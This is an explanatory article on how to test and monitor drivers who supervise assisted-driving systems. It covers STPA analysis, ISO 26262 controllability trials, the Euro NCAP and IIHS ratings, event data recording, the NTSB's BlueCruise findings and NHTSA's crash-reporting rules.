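In some of the track tests for the US braking standard, a tester presses the brake pedal one second after the warning. This measures how the car performs when the driver reacts in one second, but not how many drivers would react that quickly. If the safety case relies on the driver, testers have checked only the car's part of the safeguard.

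Testing the driver separately doesn't solve the problem, because the machine changes how the driver behaves. Saghafian and colleagues describe what the psychologist Mica Endsley calls the automation conundrum, in which operators pay less attention as the automation becomes more reliable. In the earlier example, the machine misses 1 hazard in 1,000 and the pair misses 1 in 2,000. If a software update halves the machine's misses but supervisors relax so much that they catch none of the hazards it still misses, the pair still misses 1 in 2,000, although a test of the machine alone would show a twofold improvement.

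### Finding out what to test

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find accidents that can happen when every component works as designed. STPA treats the human as one controller among several. The running example, a driver supervising automatic braking as the car approaches a stopped vehicle, is small enough to analyze in full.

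The first step is to name the losses and hazards. The loss is death or injury. One hazard is that the car gets too close to something to avoid hitting it. Another is that the car slows so abruptly that the vehicle behind hits it.

The second step is to draw the control structure, with the driver at the top, the braking software in the middle, and the brakes and car at the bottom. Commands run down the diagram and feedback runs up.

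| Link | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Driver and software | On or off, accelerator override | Warnings, status display |
| Software and car | Brake or release | Distance, closing speed, wheel speed |
| Driver and car | Brake pedal, accelerator, steering | The road ahead, the feel of braking |

In step 3, the analyst lists the unsafe control actions by checking each controller for the four ways a command can be unsafe.

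| Kind | Software | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Doesn't brake for the stopped vehicle | Doesn't brake when the software has missed it |
| Wrongly given | Brakes hard for a bridge | Presses the accelerator and cancels braking that was needed |
| Badly timed | Brakes too late to stop | Waits for the warning before braking |
| Wrong duration | Releases the brakes while the danger remains | Lifts off the brake once the car has stopped, and it rolls forward |

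**Step 4: trace each action to its causes.** Leveson assumes that every controller acts on a model of the process it controls, so the analyst looks for a wrong belief and for the feedback that produced it or failed to correct it. These are plausible causes for the driver's four actions:

| Driver's action | Wrong belief | Missing or misleading feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't brake | "The car has detected it" | The display looks the same whether the road is clear or the radar has missed something |
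| Cancels the braking | "It's braking for nothing again" | Earlier false alarms, and no sign of what the car is braking for |
| Waits for the warning | "It will warn me in time" | Warnings came early in slow traffic, and nothing shows that they come later at speed |
| Lifts off the brake | "The car will hold itself" | No signal that the software is about to release the brakes |

The software's model of the driver can also be wrong. If it treats a foot resting on the accelerator as proof that the driver has seen the vehicle, it may not brake just when the driver and the software are relying on each other. The analyst also has to consider correct commands that have no effect, such as braking on ice.

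The driver's four mistakes can all happen when every part works, so an analysis of component failures alone could miss them. STPA can show that a driver might believe the car will hold itself, but a serious limitation is that it can't show how many drivers believe this. It also covers only what the analysts think of. It is best used to list situations for trials with real drivers.

### Controllability and the size of a trial

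Carmakers already rate how well a driver could cope with a malfunction. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, covers hazards caused by malfunctions in these systems. Analysts rate each hazard for severity, exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter) and controllability (the ability of the driver or other people nearby to avoid the harm).

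| Class | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general |
| C1 | At least 99% of drivers can usually avoid harm |
| C2 | At least 90% can |
| C3 | Fewer than 90% can |

The three ratings determine how rigorously engineers must develop the system, on a scale from A to D, with D the strictest. For a fault that could kill and matters in everyday driving, C3 leads to D, C2 to C and C1 to B. A claim that drivers can cope with a fault therefore reduces what the manufacturer has to prove about the machine. If the claim is wrong, the system has been developed less rigorously and drivers can't make up for it.

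Trials can test the claim. If a share *p* of all drivers would cope, the probability that *n* randomly chosen drivers all cope is *p*ⁿ. To claim at least *p* with 95% confidence, the experimenter needs a result that would happen no more than 5% of the time if the true share were only *p*:

*p*ⁿ ≤ 0.05

With 20 drivers, *p* is about 0.86. If even one driver fails, the experimenter needs a much larger trial to make the same claim.

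| Share to be claimed | Drivers needed if all cope | Drivers needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 86% | 20 | 32 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

Each test has to use a different driver. Ten people who each take the test three times don't count as 30 drivers, because someone who copes once will probably cope again, and after the first surprise they know what to expect.

ISO 26262 nevertheless accepts 20 successes out of 20 as suitable evidence for C2, which means 90%. If only 90% of drivers could cope, a trial of 20 would have a 12% chance of a perfect result. According to the standard, a trial for C1 may need too many people to be feasible, so engineers rely largely on expert judgement. The difference between the classes matters in a large fleet. If a million cars each drive 300 hours a year and a fault occurs once in a million hours, drivers face the fault 300 times a year. About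 3 of those events cause harm if 99% of drivers cope, compared with about 42 if 86% cope.

Larger trials are also riskier for the manufacturer. A design that 99% of drivers can handle still has a 25% chance of at least one failure among 29 drivers. The manufacturer should therefore fix the number of drivers and the definition of failure beforehand. Otherwise it can keep adding drivers or repeat the trial until it gets a good result.

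ISO 26262 is also limited for supervised automation because it covers only malfunctions. When a radar works as designed but the software ignores a stationary vehicle, nothing has malfunctioned, so the case belongs to a companion standard, ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality. The controllability thresholds in ISO 26262 can still be used to rate such a case. In a test-track experiment by Trent Victor and colleagues, 21 of 76 supervising drivers hit the obstacle, so only 72% avoided it, which would be rated C3, the least controllable class.

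### What trials leave out

The calculation assumes that the participants are a random sample of the people who will use the machine, in the conditions where they will use it. A trial with 299 of the manufacturer's own employees on a dry track doesn't meet this assumption, so its result, however precise, can't be assumed to hold for the machine's users.

Simulators let experimenters stage a crash safely and repeat it identically, but participants know they can't be hurt and feel little or none of the car's movement. Test tracks restore the movement and some of the fear, but they leave out other traffic, and seeing a soft dummy car on the track suggests to participants that something is about to happen.

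In either setting, participants have usually slept, are sober and know that someone is watching them. Experimenters can withhold the moment of the failure, or describe the study as being about comfort, but ethics committees require informed consent, so they can't recruit people who don't know they are in an experiment. Most of these differences make drivers perform better than they would on an ordinary evening. Unfamiliarity can have the opposite effect, because a new user may fumble with controls that an owner knows well.

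The most serious omission in most trials is long-term use. They last an hour or two, but drivers become less attentive over weeks. A better trial would lend people the car for a month and then test them on a track with a single surprise failure. This is expensive, and each participant gives only one result, but it tests the habits people form while using the car.

Participants should also match the people who will do the job. Saghafian and colleagues cite a study of remote ship monitoring in which experienced operators were better at handling multiple alarms and avoiding unnecessary interventions. Testing students would therefore reveal little about how former ships' officers would perform in a control room, and the same applies to testing officers if the job will go to cheaper recruits.

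### How Euro NCAP scores the pair

Ratings bodies can't run a month-long trial for every new car, so they score the car's own performance and the design features that should keep the driver involved.

Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) awards up to 100 points in each of three areas:

| Area | What earns points |
|---|---|
| Vehicle assistance | Adaptive cruise control (45), steering (30), response to speed limits (25) |
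| Driver engagement | Clear name and instructions (25), display of the system's status (25), driver monitoring (25), steering that cooperates with the driver (25) |
| Safety backup | Collision avoidance (50), response to blocked sensors (25), response to a sleeping or unresponsive driver (25) |

The car's total is then

total = lower of (vehicle assistance, driver engagement) + safety backup

A car with 90 points for assistance and 60 for engagement gets 60 for the two together. Making the automation more capable does not raise the score unless the manufacturer also keeps the driver engaged. This is a sensible response to the automation conundrum. A total of 160 earns "Very good", 140 "Good", 120 "Moderate" and 100 "Entry".

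In one test, a steering input moves the car sideways at 72 km/h, as if to avoid a pothole, while instruments measure how hard the lane centring resists. Systems that yield and then keep assisting earn most of the points. In another, testers cover a camera or radar and check whether the system switches itself off within two minutes. A system name containing a form of "assist" earns 10 points, while one containing "auto" or "pilot" earns none.

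The latest published set of results available for comparison comes from June 2025, under earlier criteria. Euro NCAP's *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems* (2025) explains the grades, and Euro NCAP gives these scores, in which "competence" is the combined score for assistance and engagement:

| Car | Competence | Backup | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porsche Macan | 85% | 92% | Very good |
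| Toyota bZ4X | 83% | 89% | Very good |
| Renault 5 | 73% | 92% | Very good |
| Kia EV3 | 74% | 88% | Very good |
| XPENG G9 | 71% | 71% | Good |
| Mazda CX-80 | 62% | 79% | Good |
| Volvo EX30 | 62% | 72% | Moderate |
| MG ZS | 65% | 62% | Moderate |
| Tesla Model S | 30% | 94% | Moderate |

Tesla lost points for the name Autopilot, for its marketing, and for steering that resisted the driver and then switched off when overridden. Volvo's system did not lock drivers out after repeated hands-off alerts.

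The Tesla result also shows a weakness in the formula. An excellent backup can make up for poor engagement, which is reasonable for hazards the backup handles but not for those it misses. A good overall rating can also hide a specific gap. The Kia scored only 5 of 20 points for driver monitoring on its Euro NCAP (2025) data sheet, but was still rated "Very good" overall because it did well on information, displays and steering.

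The 2026 criteria only partly close that gap. A car must now earn at least half the points for driver monitoring and at least half for cooperative steering before it can score for driver monitoring in Euro NCAP's separate star rating. But a car with 5 of the 25 monitoring points could still score 80 for engagement, and it would be rated "Very good" if it also scored 80 for assistance and 80 for backup.

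The new criteria also let manufacturers wait 4.5 seconds instead of 3 before warning a driver about a long look away while the assistance is on, provided that the warning adapts to the situation and returns to its normal timing in at least some demanding conditions. Like the 5-second limit in UN Regulation 171, this delay is hard to defend without evidence from owners. The bonus for locking out a driver after about three distractions within half an hour is easier to defend.

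### How IIHS scores safeguards

The American ratings leave out how well the car steers and concentrate on misuse and inattention. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) sets time limits that begin when the driver disengages:

- Within 10 seconds, the car must give an alert through two channels, such as sound and light.
- Before 20 seconds, it must add a third channel or begin to slow down.
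- Within 35 seconds, it must begin to slow down in any case. It should also call for help and stay locked out for the rest of the drive.

IIHS also wants the system to refuse to work if the driver is unbelted or has switched off emergency braking or lane departure prevention.

Of the first 14 systems IIHS tested, only Lexus Teammate was rated acceptable. It began its alerts after 4 seconds and slowed the car after 16. Two systems were rated marginal and the other 11 poor. Both systems on the Ford Mustang Mach-E were rated poor, even though Ford's attention reminders met every requirement. IIHS weights some areas more heavily than others. No system did well in every area, but at least one did well in each, which suggests that manufacturers could fix many of these weaknesses with existing technology.

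The tester simulates distraction by looking down and holding a foam block, so the ratings measure how the car responds to an inattentive driver. Only records from cars in use can show whether a real driver looks up, understands and brakes.

### What the machine should record

After a crash, investigators need to work out whether the machine failed to detect the hazard, failed to warn the driver, or warned a driver who did not respond, because each problem needs a different remedy.

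| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The mode in force and the mode on the display | Whether the driver had reason to think the car was steering |
| Objects detected, and how the software classified them | Whether the machine missed the hazard or misjudged it |
| Alerts requested and alerts actually presented | Whether a missing warning came from the software or from a faulty speaker |
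| Gaze, and the monitoring system's verdict on it | Whether the driver looked away or the camera was wrong |
| Steering and pedal inputs, including overrides | Who controlled the car, and whether one cancelled the other's command |
| Faults and refused activations | Whether the driver tried to use a system that wasn't available |

A log entry showing that the software requested a chime doesn't confirm that the chime sounded, just as the valve light at Three Mile Island showed the command sent to the valve and not whether the valve had closed. The car could confirm that an alert was presented by measuring the current through the speaker or having the display acknowledge each message. All the records also need a common clock, because an error of half a second can reverse the recorded order of a warning and the driver's response.

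Recording a driver's eyes raises a privacy concern, which the car can largely address by storing where the driver looked instead of the video, and by continually overwriting the data unless there is a crash. But the record needs to cover more than a few seconds. In San Antonio, the Ford's gaze record covered only the last 5 seconds before the crash, so the NTSB had to combine it with two alerts to estimate how long the driver had looked away during the last 30 seconds.

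### Missing records in the BlueCruise crashes

That was one of several gaps that the NTSB reported in March 2026. In San Antonio, the main BlueCruise module recorded nothing of the crash. Ford suggested a sudden loss of power, but police photos showed the car's hazard lights still flashing afterwards, and investigators never found out why the module had recorded nothing. No other module recorded collision warnings, so there was no direct record of whether the driver had received one. Separate data that the car was sending to Ford ended five and a half minutes before impact.

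The module in the Philadelphia car worked, but Ford had designed it to keep only 2 seconds of data from before a crash. Its forward-facing pictures had very low resolution. Investigators needed Ford's help to read the data, and Ford needed a special tool from the supplier of the driver monitoring system. Without that help, neither the NTSB nor the police could have established that BlueCruise was on.

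Ford had broken no recording rule, because the United States has none for automation. Nearly all new American cars have an event data recorder, and in 2024 NHTSA extended the required recording from 5 seconds before a crash to 20. The change covers basic data such as speed, but not what the automation was doing. NHTSA had planned to consider adding automation data but dropped the idea in 2025. The European Union requires recorders that capture the state of safety systems for the last 30 seconds. This requirement has applied to new models since 2022 and to all new cars since 2024.

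In April letters, the NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to require every new Level 2 car to record whether the system was available, when it was on or would not switch on, what alerts it gave, and any faults. This list is a minimum, and these records would have settled several open points in San Antonio. But the list doesn't mention gaze or detected objects, and "driver alerts" could mean either requests or sounds. NHTSA should specify both if it adopts the proposal.

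### The US crash-reporting order

Recorders help with one crash at a time. Since 2021, NHTSA has also ordered manufacturers to report crashes that involve automation, to find patterns across crashes. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) covers Level 2 systems as well as Levels 3 to 5, and it also applies to makers of add-on equipment, including comma.ai.

A company must report a Level 2 crash on a public road if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end, and if the crash

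- killed someone or sent someone to hospital,
- involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user being struck, or
- set off an airbag in any of the vehicles.

A failed attempt to switch the system on also counts. The 30-second window prevents manufacturers from leaving out a crash because the automation switched off just before impact, but it also means they must report crashes that the automation had nothing to do with. Driverless-vehicle companies must also report many minor crashes every month.

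The current version took effect on 16 June 2025 and loosened the rules in three ways. Companies now have five days to report any serious crash, whereas they previously had one day to report the worst ones. Mayer Brown (2025) describes this change as part of an effort to streamline reporting. FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) notes that multiple companies no longer have to report the same crash unless they have materially different information. A Level 2 crash no longer has to be reported just because a vehicle was towed away, although the NTSB's 2026 report still lists that criterion.

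Fewer duplicates should make the data easier to use, since NHTSA warns that multiple reports of one crash can distort its totals. The longer deadline does little harm. Dropping tow-aways does more harm, because it removes crashes that were serious enough to disable a car but happened to injure no one. It also means that a fall in Level 2 reports after June 2025 would not be evidence that the systems had become safer.

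A larger problem is that the reporting deadline runs only from when the company learns of the crash. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum nearly two weeks after it happened, and of the Philadelphia crash a month after it happened, when the NTSB contacted the company. The data Ford's cars sent the company did not include whether an airbag had gone off. From July 2021 to December 2025, Ford reported 35 Level 2 crashes, while Tesla reported 2,439, about 85% of the total. Tesla learned of 83% of its crashes from data its cars transmitted. Tesla's systems may also crash more often or drive more miles, but the difference is partly due to Tesla's greater ability to detect crashes.

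The NTSB therefore wants new Level 2 cars to notify their manufacturers automatically of reportable crashes. In 2017 it also asked for the number of miles driven with the automation on, which the order still doesn't require. Without those miles, nobody can calculate crash rates from the reports or compare manufacturers.

Even with complete reports and mileage data, regulators would see only the cases in which both the machine and the human failed. A driver who brakes in time for a vehicle that the software missed generates no report. To estimate how often supervisors miss what the machine has missed, a manufacturer must also count those successful interventions. It could start with a random sample of the moments when a driver braked hard or swerved while the automation was on, and check the sensor data for a real hazard in each case.
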